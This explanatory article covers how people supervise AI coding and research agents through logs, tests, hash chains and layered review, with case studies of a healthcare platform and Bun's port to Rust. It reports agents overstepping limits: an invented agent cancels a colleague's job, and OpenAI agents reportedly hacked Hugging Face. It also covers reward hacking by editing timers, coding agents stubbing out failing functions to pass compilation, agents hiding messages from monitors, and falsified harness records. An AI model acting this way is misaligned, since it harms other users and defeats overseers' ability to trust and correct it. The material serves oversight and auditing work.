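# Supervising AI agents that write code and do research: logs, tests, scores and human review

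## What a supervisor has to work with

Software engineers use the term "AI agent" to mean a language model that runs in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as opening a file or starting a program. A separate program, called the harness, executes the action and returns the result to the model, which then proposes the next action. The loop continues until the agent submits its work or the harness ends the session. Companies use agents to write software, run experiments and draft reports on the results. The people responsible for this work rarely watch it step by step. They supervise it through records of what the agent did, through tests and scores, and by reading some of the work themselves.

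In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) define oversight of AI research as a person understanding the process and exercising informed control over it to get the desired outputs. They argue that an agent's logs and reasoning text make its work easier to audit than the same work by a human. But agents can also produce more code, experiments and decisions per hour, all of which somebody has to review.

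### How much agents now do

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared code base as of May 2026. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The 80% figure is self-reported and counts lines that reached production, and Anthropic concedes that its method of attributing them has gaps.

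Anthropic has since given a higher figure in its stock-market filing. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reported that, according to the filing, Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the code base in September 2026. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) pointed out that the filing does not define a contribution, which could be a line or a whole set of changes. Anthropic also warns in the filing that third parties have not verified several of its operating metrics. Company leaders had already put the share at 90% or more when they included scripts and experimental code, so the rise from 80% to 90% may be due as much to the way of counting as to any change in practice.

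Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported in September that, by the company's count, some 30,000 agents were working on research and engineering tasks at any given moment in August 2026 on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor examines every action before execution. That month it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 in total. A separate system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts (step-by-step records of agents' work) a week for further automatic review, and about 50 cases a week reach a person. The blocked share is not a base rate, meaning the share of all runs in which the behaviour a supervisor is looking for occurs, because a monitor can stop harmless actions and let harmful ones through.

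People are already slower than agents in much of this work. By August, agents directed by individual employees put in six times as many hours as those employees, but spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, which drew on a study by Anthropic.

There is outside evidence on a somewhat different question. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reported METR's estimate that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, mostly because of the use of AI in research. Anthropic's researchers still used the models mainly as assistants. METR cautioned that its index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and so may overstate the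 real gain. It also disclosed that Anthropic had removed from the public version most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions.

### One run, from instruction to merge

The small, invented job below shows what an agent leaves for a supervisor to look at. It resembles a test that Anthropic repeats with every model it releases, in which Claude must make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about 3 times the original speed in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic adds that the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that nobody should read it as a real-world training speedup.

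Suppose an engineer has a training script that takes 40 minutes. She tells an agent to make it faster without making the trained model worse. The agent may edit only the files in the training folder, and it must not touch the tests or other people's jobs on the shared machines. Her instruction starts a run, which is one agent's work on one task from first instruction to final submission.

The agent reads the script and times it. It finds that the processor sits idle while data loads, so it rewrites the loading code to fetch the next batch of examples while the model is still processing the current one. It runs the project's tests, and one fails because the new code drops the last, incomplete batch. The agent fixes this and reruns the tests, then switches part of the arithmetic to a shorter number format that the hardware handles faster. All tests pass, and the script now takes 10 minutes.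 The agent writes a summary and opens a pull request, a proposed change to the shared code base that is checked before it is merged. The engineer looks it over and merges it.

Five things remain from the run:

| What remains | Where it comes from | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The harness stores the messages, any reasoning text that the developer keeps, each tool call (an action that the model requests) and each result | The order of events, including attempts that the agent abandoned | Events outside the harness; the real cause of the model's choices |
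| Code changes | Version-control software compares the files before and after | Exactly which lines differ | Whatever the agent did that changed no file |
| Test results | The test program reports pass or fail for each test | Behaviour in the cases that somebody thought to test | All other cases |
| Benchmark score | A timer runs the same fixed task before and after: 40 minutes, then 10 | Speed on that task and that machine | Whether the trained model is as good as before |
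| Summary | The model writes it | Where the engineer might look first | Whether it is accurate |

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. The one here has a single task, while public benchmarks have more. In SWE-bench, a standard test of software engineering, a model receives a real code base and a real bug report, and has to write a change that fixes the bug and passes the project's own tests.

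The summary is the quickest of the five to read but the weakest evidence, because the model composes it freely. To reconstruct the run, an outsider would need the whole audit trail, which includes all five plus the records that the agent does not write, such as the shared machines' log of which jobs started and stopped.

The agent received a test result or a timing after almost every edit. Frequent automatic signals like these, rather than a single result at the end, are called dense feedback. Many people expect dense feedback to make coding and machine-learning research easy to supervise, because a program can check each step with little effort and mistakes show up while they are still small. On this view, a person only has to choose the goal and the measure, and the agent can do the rest without guidance.

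### Correct work and permitted work

The engineer needs to know whether the result is correct, which here means that the faster script trains a model as good as the old one did. She also needs to know whether the agent stayed within the limits she set. A run can meet either requirement without meeting the other, and tests and timings mainly help her check correctness.

Suppose the new script has no faults, but the agent found the shared machine busy and stopped a colleague's job to get a clean timing. All the tests pass, and the pull request doesn't show that the agent stopped the job, because doing so changed no files in the code base. The command appears in the transcript and the machine's log, but an engineer who reads only the code will merge the change without learning of it.

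An agent can stay within its editing permissions, describe its work honestly, and still submit faulty code. For example, the project's tests might train a tiny model for one minute, while on the full-size model the shorter number format lets rounding errors build up and makes the trained model worse. The timer doesn't measure this, and a search of the transcript for misconduct would find none. A hidden test, which the agent can't see or edit while it works, might catch the fault if it trained the full-size model. The run would then count as a silent miss, meaning that the agent submitted the work as complete but it failed a test the agent never saw.

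Both failures can also happen at once. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent gets a better score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, for example by cutting the training short or editing the timer.

AI companies are concerned about whether their models do only what they are permitted to do. In September 2026, Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI had paused some training of its models after finding that they had hacked external systems of Hugging Face, a startup. A score for the models' assigned work, however high, could not have shown whether they had stayed within what was permitted.

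A supervisor can judge whether an agent's work is correct by examining the product. To supervise the agent's conduct, she can examine the record of what it did or set up restrictions that make forbidden actions impossible. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes an operator who relied heavily on such restrictions. She had no formal software-engineering training and used agents to build a platform for a healthcare practice that handled tasks such as scheduling and payroll. She could not realistically read all the code. The system's architecture and file permissions kept production data out of the agents' reach, and no change went live until she had inspected it in a private staging copy and approved it.

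An approval gate is a stop like this, where the agent's action waits until a person agrees to it. The restriction on data limited what a faulty change or a straying agent could reach, but it could not show whether the code was right. For the training script, the equivalent would be an account without permission to stop other people's jobs. If there is only a written instruction, the engineer has to check the records to see whether the agent obeyed it.

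### Why believe a check?

Even if the tests pass and the records show nothing suspicious, the engineer still needs a reason to trust the tests beyond the fact that they passed. In software testing, an oracle is whatever decides whether a program's output is right. Trustworthy oracles are often hard to find, which testers call the oracle problem.

The output of some programs is easy to check. Anyone can confirm that a sorted list is in order and still has all its entries. But nobody knows in advance exactly what model a training script should produce, so the engineer's natural substitute is to compare the two scripts by their final loss, which measures how badly the trained model predicts examples it did not train on.

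But training involves chance, so the same script ends with a slightly different loss each time. Suppose the standard deviation between runs is σ = 0.008 and she wants to detect a worsening of d = 0.01. If she runs each script n times, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). For d to be at least two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance, n must be at least 8σ²/d² = 5.12. She therefore needs six runs of each script, or five hours of computing at 40 minutes per run for one script and 10 for the other. Even then, a check that flags only differences above two standard errors would miss a worsening of exactly 0.01 about four times in ten.

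A false accept occurs when a check passes wrong work. If the supervisor lowers the loss threshold, she will get fewer false accepts but more false rejects, in which the check fails correct work. Loss is also a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the outcome people want. A model can reach the loss a team asked for and still answer customers' questions poorly.

A supervisor can use a judge model, a language model that reads transcripts or outputs and labels them, but someone still has to check the judge's labels. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks was 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The judge was also Claude, and it counted a session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing correction. The reliability of the 76% figure therefore depends on how often the judge is right.

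Several verdicts on the healthcare platform were trusted more than they should have been. Some monitors confirmed that intermediate steps of a backup had occurred, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running and produced no failure message. One report's pass rate counted only the checks that returned a result, so if 20 of 100 checks had never run and the other 80 had passed, it would have shown 100%. The most damaging error came from a monitor that classified legitimate long-running work as a failure and disrupted operations by repeatedly attempting an automatic repair.

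The case covers one platform and one operator, who helped design both the system and its checks, so it cannot show how common such faults are. Ferris and Bonilla found that staging worked well for behaviour the operator could try out herself, such as a page or a workflow. The clearest failures were in backups, audits and automatic recovery, where her only evidence was the software's own reports.

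## Keep a record that others can check

The clearest failures on the healthcare platform happened where the operator had only the software's own reports. An agent's transcript has the same weakness, because the harness that runs the agent also writes the transcript. If a colleague or customer disputes what the agent did, the supervisor needs entries detailed enough to reconstruct the run and evidence from outside the harness to check them against.

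### What each entry must hold

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype that records eight kinds of information about every action. It stores the action the model proposed, the rules the framework checked it against, any human approval, and the command that actually ran. It also stores what changed, the documents and environment the agent was working from, the versions of its code and tools, and the identity of any agent that delegated the work. Because the recorder keeps the proposed action and the command in separate fields, an investigator can see whether the request changed before it ran.

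In the invented training job, the agent stopped a colleague's job to get a clean timing. Suppose it had handed the timing to a second agent, which then stopped the job. A full entry for that action might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What a supervisor loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 September 2026, 10:42:07 UTC | The order of events across different logs |
| Agent | speedup-2, with its model version | Which of several agents acted |
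| Parent agent | speedup-1 | Who passed the task on |
| Instruction | "Time the new script on an idle machine" | Whether the engineer's limits reached this agent |
| Tool call | Cancel job 48213 | Which job the agent stopped |
| Result | Job 48213 stopped | Whether the command took effect |
| Code and data | Code version 7be41c, dataset version 12 | The means to repeat the timing |
| Credential | Team account that may stop any job in the group | Why the machine allowed the command |
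| Approval | None | Whether a person agreed beforehand |
| Shared identifier | run-311, step 58 | The link to the machine's own job log |

In this example, the instruction field shows that the first agent never passed on the rule about other people's jobs.

Logs often omit the arguments of a call, such as the number of the job to cancel. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) examines a draft on agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. The draft's minimum audit fields include the action requested, but not the arguments that determine its effect. A log that met only this minimum could record that an agent cancelled a job without recording whose job it was.

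Researchers disagree about whether to keep the model's reasoning text. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because its form varies between models, it can contain private or proprietary material, and some providers' contracts may forbid logging it. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which draws on more than 100 contributors, advises developers to log it, including plans the agent rejected. The tool call and its result are enough to show that the agent stopped the job. The reasoning text may help explain why, although the same model wrote it.

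### Who writes the record

The agent writes both its summary and the commit messages, the short notes stored with each saved change to the code. In either one, it can leave out the cancelled job or report a test it never ran.

The harness writes the transcript automatically, which makes the transcript more dependable, but it can still have gaps. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the program that wrote it. They also ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used research harness that accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent three in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and requested a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Records were missing tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The rejected calls never ran, but a supervisor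 looking for attempts at forbidden actions would have missed them.

Most records in the study were better. Of 365 unaltered records, 33 would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. But a reader can't reliably tell from a record itself whether it is one of the 33, even by reading carefully. When the researchers planted small alterations, panels of three human readers caught 37% of the altered records by majority vote and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean ones.

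Outside infrastructure produces a third kind of record, which includes network logs, file-access logs and the shared machines' job lists. Dai and colleagues built a version of this for their experiments, using a separate program that kept a ledger of all traffic between the harness and the model, every process that started and every file that changed. They then compared this ledger with the harness's record. Anything in the ledger but missing from the record was an omission, and anything in the record but missing from the ledger was an invention or a rewrite.

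On the GPT-5.5 runs, for which the researchers had fixed all the comparison rules in advance, the method caught 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. An earlier test caught 109 of 115, but its false-alarm rate is harder to judge because the researchers wrote some of the exceptions while looking at the records. The method flagged 37 of 115 clean records with only the exceptions written in advance, and one after the researchers added the rest. All the tasks were short, at most seven minutes each.

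The record needed to cover both the model's traffic and the machine's activity. In one experiment, a modified harness changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached the model or the transcript, so the log of model traffic also contained the false result. The machine's log had the test program's exit code, a number that signals success or failure, and this exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. That log held only the exit code, not the text of the test output.

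The software developer Simon Willison (2026) was puzzled that OpenAI had not noticed its agents breaking out of a test environment and attacking Hugging Face in July. He wrote on his website, "Surely they'd be monitoring network traffic closely?" In August, he suggested that a company training a model on thousands of tasks in parallel could easily miss a few agents leaving each other messages in file names. According to Inc. Russia, he prefers detailed network logs and conventional analysis to AI monitors, because a model that suspects another model is watching may try to deceive the monitor.

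Anthropic has acknowledged a similar lapse. A misconfiguration gave Claude live internet access during cybersecurity evaluations, and the company said it and its evaluation partner could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

Willison's preference is sound within limits, since the agent doesn't write the network log and will find it hard to explain away what the log shows. But on an encrypted connection, the log usually shows where data went and how much, but not the content. It may also not record the cancellation of a job on the same machine. And if an agent and a person share an account, the log may not show which of them acted.

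An organisation affected by agents' actions can also keep a record. Willison reported in October that the Wikimedia Foundation had searched its own sites and found that OpenAI's agents had made edits, generated heavy traffic, and tried and failed to exploit a note-taking tool.

### What a second record can settle

Zhao and colleagues describe a hypothetical firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. Under the firm's written policy, a separate authorization server must issue a permission that names the recipient and the attachment. For one email, the server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11, and the mail gateway logged the delivery four seconds later with the same recipient and attachment. The agent's log matched both, so this email met the policy.

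For another email, the agent's log contained only a confirmation from its own chat window. The gateway had delivered the email, and the server's complete log held no permission for it. That one email disproves the firm's claim about all of them. A third email also had no permission on record, but the firm had lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. Zhao and colleagues call this case "undecidable", because the permission may have existed.

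A claim about every action takes much more evidence to support than to disprove. Suppose the engineer wants to show that her agent stopped nobody else's job, and she has only the transcript. The transcript would be identical whether the agent stopped no jobs or stopped one and the harness left that out, so any rule that uses only the transcript must give the same verdict in both cases. If the verdict is that the claim is supported, it is wrong in the second case. Zhao and colleagues prove this for any record that only the audited party writes. The machine's job log would distinguish the two cases, provided that it records every cancellation and the agent can't edit it.

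### What a hash chain proves

A supervisor also needs to know whether anyone changed the log after the run. A common safeguard is the hash chain, an idea that *NovaFabric* (2026) traces to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping digital documents. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short value of fixed length. Even a small change to the text gives a different value, and for a good function such as SHA-256 nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same value. The chain hashes each log entry together with the hash of the entry before it:

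h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Here H is the hash function, h(i) is the hash stored with entry i, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. The table shows three entries from the training job. Its hashes are made up and have four characters instead of the 64 that SHA-256 would give.

| i | Original entry | Stored hash | Entry after tampering | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:41 List running jobs | 3c9a | Unchanged | 3c9a |
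| 2 | 10:42 Cancel job 48213 | b071 | 10:42 Wait for job 48213 | 5e2d |
| 3 | 10:43 Start timing | e4f8 | Unchanged | 91c6 |

Suppose someone rewrites entry 2 and leaves the stored hashes alone. A checker who recomputes the chain gets 5e2d where the log has b071, so she knows something changed at entry 2. If the person also replaces b071 with 5e2d, the mismatch moves to entry 3, because each hash depends on the one before. Recomputing every hash to the end removes all the mismatches. Then only someone who kept the original final hash, e4f8, can detect the change, because the chain now ends in 91c6. Keeping that hash also makes it possible to detect deletion of the last entry, which would otherwise leave a shorter but consistent chain.

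The latest hash therefore has to be stored where the owner of the log can't change it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that even an append-only log requires trust in the operator if the operator alone controls it. Bindschaedler and colleagues think write-once storage is enough for audits inside one company, and that a time-stamping service can suit two organisations that agreed on it beforehand. They recommend a public blockchain for disputes between parties that never agreed on a neutral intermediary. Depositing one hash for every 100 events cost them $2.30 per 100,000 events. An intruder can still rewrite anything logged after the latest deposit, so more frequent deposits leave fewer events exposed.

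A hash chain can't show that the harness recorded events truthfully or completely. Dai and colleagues added a chain to aider, a coding agent, and made its harness falsify the record during 28 runs. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model hadn't produced. The chain passed verification every time, but comparing the record with the outside ledger exposed all 28 falsifications. In the training job, a harness that never logged the cancellation would produce a valid chain of two entries.

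### Storage, privacy and retention

The chain itself adds little storage or delay. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured 512 bytes of extra storage and 48 microseconds of delay per event on synthetic workloads. At a billion events a month, about as many decisions as Anthropic's monitor analysed in August, the chain would add 512 gigabytes a month. Prompts, files and program output can take far more space, and a second record adds to the total. Dai and colleagues' ledger had to be at least 1.08 times the size of the records it checked. In practice it was 2.78 times their size, because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the researchers kept each version.

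*We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) argues that logging every model call, reasoning step and tool call becomes impractical for a company such as a bank. It recommends keeping more detail where the risk is higher, and cites the example of network engineers who record one packet in a thousand. Sampling works for estimating how often something common happens, but a one-in-a-thousand sample would miss a single cancelled job 999 times out of 1,000, so it can't show that the agent never cancelled one. It would be more useful to log every action that changes something, with its arguments, and to sample the bulky material that agents only read.

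Logs are often harder to join than to store, because different teams and companies hold them. The draft *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, submitted to the IETF, observes that existing systems often log isolated events without recording the chain of delegation behind them. If entries lack a shared identifier, an investigator has to match them by time, even though many agents may have acted in the same second. Giving each agent its own credentials would help, but the Singapore AI Safety Institute notes that some agents exist too briefly for permanent credentials and need temporary ones.

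Detailed logs also create a privacy risk because they can contain passwords and customers' data. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive only those three keys. The protection is weaker if a court compels the company to hand over the key for a whole batch, because anyone who has it can derive the key to every event in the batch.

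A company may also have to delete personal data without breaking the hash chain. The system in *aiAuthZ* (2026) erases the encrypted contents after a set period but keeps the row, whose hash covers the decision and a digest of the contents. An auditor can still verify that the decision was made.

A short retention period can destroy evidence before anyone knows they need it. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that some organisations affected by Anthropic's evaluations learned of the activity only months after it began, when Anthropic notified them. A 30-day limit would have erased the earliest entries. The firm adds that logs are a control only if someone reviews them or an alert prompts a review.

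### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use such systems.

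None of these duties applies yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them and entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the law firm COBALT reported. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, must comply from 2 December 2027, and systems embedded in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

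An agent that speeds up a training script belongs to neither group, so the Act doesn't require a log of its run. Article 2 also exempts AI systems built and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A separate exemption covers research, testing and development work on AI systems before they go on the market or into service, except testing in real-world conditions. A laboratory that uses a general commercial coding agent can't rely on the exemption for research-only systems, because the developer didn't build the agent solely for research. The logging duty still doesn't apply to the laboratory's ordinary coding work, because that use is not high-risk. If the laboratory used the same agent to rank job applicants, the duty could apply from December 2027.

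Zhao and colleagues note that even where Article 12 applies, it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. It also allows the provider's own software to write the log. Technical standards may add detail. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format with hash chaining, meant to address the Act's requirements, but it is still an individual's draft and not an adopted IETF standard.

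## Build the checks in layers

A complete log would show that the engineer's agent rewrote the data loading and switched to a shorter number format, but not whether either change was right. She could read all the new code herself, but that stops being practical when agents write more than people can read. Ferris and Bonilla compare this to the 1950s, when FORTRAN replaced much handwritten machine code with automatic translation. As checking every machine instruction became impractical, programmers began to rely on correctness proofs, standard test suites and, much later, random programs run through several compilers to see whether the results agreed. Ferris and Bonilla concede that the comparison is limited, because an agent, unlike a compiler, has to guess what an incomplete request means and may be able to change its own tests.

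No single check catches every kind of error, so teams usually put a change through several.

### From specification to staging

A written specification comes before any code. The engineer asked for a faster script that doesn't make the trained model worse. A specification would add that the final loss on the full-size model may rise by at most 0.01, that the script must use every training example once per pass, and that the agent may stop only its own jobs. If the agent has to submit a plan first, she can correct a misunderstanding with little effort. But a specification can't catch coding errors, and it omits whatever its author didn't think of.

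Static checks, such as those done by compilers, type checkers and security scanners, examine code without running it. They catch misspelled names, text where the program needs a number, and some dangerous uses of memory, but not well-formed code that does the wrong thing. A type checker would have accepted the first version of the agent's new data loader, which dropped the last, incomplete batch.

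A unit test runs a small piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A regression test repeats a case that once failed, so that the same fault can't return unnoticed. One of the project's tests caught the dropped batch. An agent that can see the tests may write code that works for the tested cases and little else. Hidden tests catch this, because the agent can't fit its code to inputs it has never seen, but they become less useful each time the supervisor tells the agent details of a failure. Both visible and hidden tests miss cases that nobody thought of.

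Property-based testing depends less on which cases the tester chooses. The tester states a rule that must always hold, and a program generates many inputs to try to break it. For the data loader, the rule could be that every example comes out exactly once. With a batch size of 32, a unit test with 1,024 examples would pass even if the loader dropped incomplete batches, because the examples fill exactly 32 batches. With 1,000 examples, the last batch holds only eight, and the test would fail. Randomly chosen sizes would produce a case like this almost at once. The test checks only the stated rule, so it would still pass if the loader delivered every example once but with the wrong label.

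A differential test gives the same input to two programs and compares the outputs. The engineer could compare the old and new loaders this way without working out the right answer herself. The comparison misses any fault that both programs share, and someone has to decide which differences are acceptable.

All these tests may pass only because of something on the agent's machine, such as a package the agent installed but never listed. The 10-minute timing could also depend on data that an earlier run prepared. To rule this out, a separate system can fetch the submitted version onto a fresh machine, build it as it would for release, and repeat the tests and the timing. This won't catch wrong or incomplete tests, which will pass there too.

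A separate agent can then review the change for edits outside the permitted folder and for errors that no test covers, such as two processes writing to the same file at once. It will miss some faults and report others that don't exist. It also can't check the code against a requirement nobody has given it.

Last, a person tries the change in staging. She may find that a payroll page works as specified but lacks a figure the staff need. She is unlikely to see a fault that occurs once in ten thousand uses, and she can't tell from using the pages whether last night's backup can be restored.

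### The arithmetic of layers

Several weak layers can together remove most defects. In an invented example, agents submit 1,000 changes, of which 200 are defective. The automated tests miss 40% of defects, the reviewing agent misses 30% and the human trial misses 25%. If the layers are independent, meaning that a defect that gets past one is no more likely than any other to get past the next, then 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.25 = 3% of the defects, or six changes, get past all three.

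Now suppose that a tenth of the defects are invisible to every layer, and the layers catch the rest at the same rates as before. The table assumes that no layer rejects correct work.

| | Independent layers | A tenth of defects invisible |
|---|---|---|
| Defective changes submitted | 200 | 200 (20 of them invisible) |
| Left after automated tests | 80 | 92 |
| Left after agent review | 24 | 41.6 |
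| Left after human trial | 6 | 25.4 |
| Correct changes accepted | 800 | 800 |
| Defective share of accepted changes | 0.7% | 3.1% |

The tenth of defects that are invisible to every layer makes the defective share about four times as large. A fourth layer that missed 30% of the visible defects would lower the share only from 3.1% to 2.6%, and no number of further layers could bring it below 2.4%. Making half of the invisible defects visible to the existing three layers would help more, lowering the share to 1.9%.

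Each layer also rejects some correct work. If each of the three rejects 5% of correct changes, about 114 of the 800 correct ones come back for rework.

A supervisor can't estimate from the checks' results how many defects none of the checks can detect, and has to learn this from faults that turn up later. For each fault, the supervisor then has to work out why every layer missed it.

### Where shared blind spots come from

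Layers often miss the same faults when one model family does most of the writing, testing and reviewing. Training scripts commonly drop an incomplete last batch on purpose. A model that has seen many such scripts might do the same in a loader that should keep every example, then test it with 1,024 examples, which common batch sizes divide evenly. A second copy of the model might then review the code and see nothing odd. All three layers would have missed the fault for the same reason.

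On the healthcare platform, Anthropic's Claude models wrote the code, reviewed it before merging and carried out wider audits. The reviewing agents started without access to the development conversation, so the coding agent's explanations couldn't sway them, but Ferris and Bonilla acknowledge that the reviewers may have shared its blind spots. For difficult decisions, the operator could also put the same question to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, none of which saw the others' answers. Mixing providers probably reduces shared blind spots, though the models may well have learned from much of the same public code. Ferris and Bonilla didn't measure how often reviewers missed faults because they were from the same model family as the coding agent.

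Faults can also pass from the code into its tests. Ferris and Bonilla cite research by Dong Huang and colleagues, who found that models write tests that are less accurate and detect fewer bugs when the prompt contains incorrect code. An agent that sees the faulty loader may take the loader's output as the expected result. It would be safer for an agent that hasn't seen the code to write the tests from the specification.

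That precaution fails if the specification is ambiguous and everyone misreads it the same way. Suppose it requires the new model to be "no worse than the old one", and the agents take this to mean the tiny model that the project's tests train for one minute. The code could pass the hidden tests and the review even if the full-size model were worse. The engineer could catch the mistake when she approves the plan, or by training the full-size model herself.

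### The healthcare platform

Ferris and Bonilla interviewed the platform's operator in June and August 2026 and, where they could, checked what she said against six months of project records. She had added her layers as failures exposed weaknesses rather than designing them in advance.

At the start of each session, the coding agent reread a rulebook and the current task lists, because it kept no memory of earlier sessions. The operator described a feature and approved or revised the agent's plan. Once the code was written, the project's tests ran on it, a separate agent reviewed it, and the operator tried it herself in staging. She could also start fresh agents to audit wider parts of the system. When someone confirmed a fault, the coding agent fixed it, looked for similar faults elsewhere and, where appropriate, added a regression test. Agents could propose new lessons for later sessions,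 but the operator decided which ones to keep.

She was also wary of the tests and told the researchers, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." Checking a test meant recreating the failure and confirming that the test then failed.

Ferris and Bonilla compared the accumulated checks with four security references not used to build them. Two were OWASP Foundation lists of common risks, one for web applications and one for the interfaces between programs. The others were MITRE's list of 25 software weaknesses and the relevant parts of the US security rule for health data. The checks covered 69 of the 84 items, or 82%. That is a high share for someone with no formal training, but it doesn't show that each check worked. The references are also public, so the models may have learned them in training.

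Ferris and Bonilla draw four concerns from several checks that did not work as intended. The table presents these concerns as questions to ask of any check. Its last column adds an ordinary remedy for each, but these remedies were not tested in the case.

| Question | What went wrong | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Does the check observe the intended outcome, or only a proxy? | Backup monitors confirmed intermediate steps, not a usable backup | Restore a backup regularly and open the files |
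| Is there evidence that it ran? | An audit stopped without producing a failure | Send an alert when an expected report doesn't arrive |
| Do missing or empty results stay visible? | A pass rate left out checks that returned nothing | Divide by the number of checks scheduled |
| Can a wrong result trigger harmful action at once? | A monitor mistook long-running work for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it | Have the monitor alert a person, who decides on the repair |

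A single case with no comparison can't show that this workflow led to fewer defects than another would have. Ferris and Bonilla also didn't assess whether the platform complied with health-privacy law, and they warn that the account may be too favourable because the operator helped build the platform. The failures are firmer evidence than the successes, because one monitor that checked the wrong thing proves that this can happen.

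### The port of Bun to Rust

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a project that, unlike the healthcare operator's, had an earlier version of the software whose behaviour could serve as a standard. Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, now works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in how the story comes across. In May 2026 he used up to 64 Claude agents at a time to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. The translation took 11 days and about $165,000 of model use at list prices. He wanted to end a long series of memory faults, such as using memory after freeing it, many of which Rust's compiler rejects.

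This task was unusually easy to check. The old program already defined the right behaviour, and its test suite was older than the port. Bun's developers had written the tests in TypeScript, so the tests didn't depend on Bun's own language. On one Linux system, the suite ran 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million comparisons. The agents also translated file by file and kept the structure, so Sumner and the reviewing agents could compare old and new code side by side. He merged the port on 14 May, after the whole suite passed on all six platforms. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test, and that he checked by hand that the tests were running.

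In addition to the test suite, two agents reviewed every line before it entered the code base. They saw each change without its author's reasoning and had instructions to assume it was wrong. In one case, they found that code that had compiled without errors would make Bun free memory while another library was still using it. When Sumner asked the coding agents to get the code to compile, they began replacing functions that had errors with placeholders. He changed their instructions and told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

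Rust's compiler can't rule out every memory fault, because programmers may mark blocks of code as unsafe and take responsibility for them. By July, such blocks made up about 4% of Bun's Rust code. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which an AI model generated a week after the merge, counted 13,365 uses of unsafe code. The developers run a growing part of the code under Miri, a tool that detects certain memory errors as the code runs. According to Rust's documentation, Miri checks only the particular execution it runs, so other inputs or different timing could still cause an error.

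By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, things that had worked before the port and no longer did. The developers had fixed all of them. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one place, the Zig code updated data inside an assertion, a statement that checks an assumption while the program runs. Rust leaves the equivalent statement out of release builds, so the update didn't run there. Debug builds worked, so only a test of the release build could have caught the bug.

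Another regression came from a placeholder. An agent had written 64 where the original used 2,048, with a comment saying the number was temporary. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects reached the limit. The port had left many such notes. In June, Sumner worked through 2,327 of them in *Resolve the audited TODO(port)/TODO(b2)/PORT NOTE backlog* (2026), and some marked real but small bugs. The whole test suite had passed with these notes still in the code.

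Fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to make it fail. According to Sumner, the developers were continuously fuzzing Bun's runtime functions before the port. After the merge, they started doing the same for its parsers, the parts that read code and data files. By July the new fuzzer had run the parsers 100 billion times. This led to about 15 pull requests with fixes, which people reviewed.

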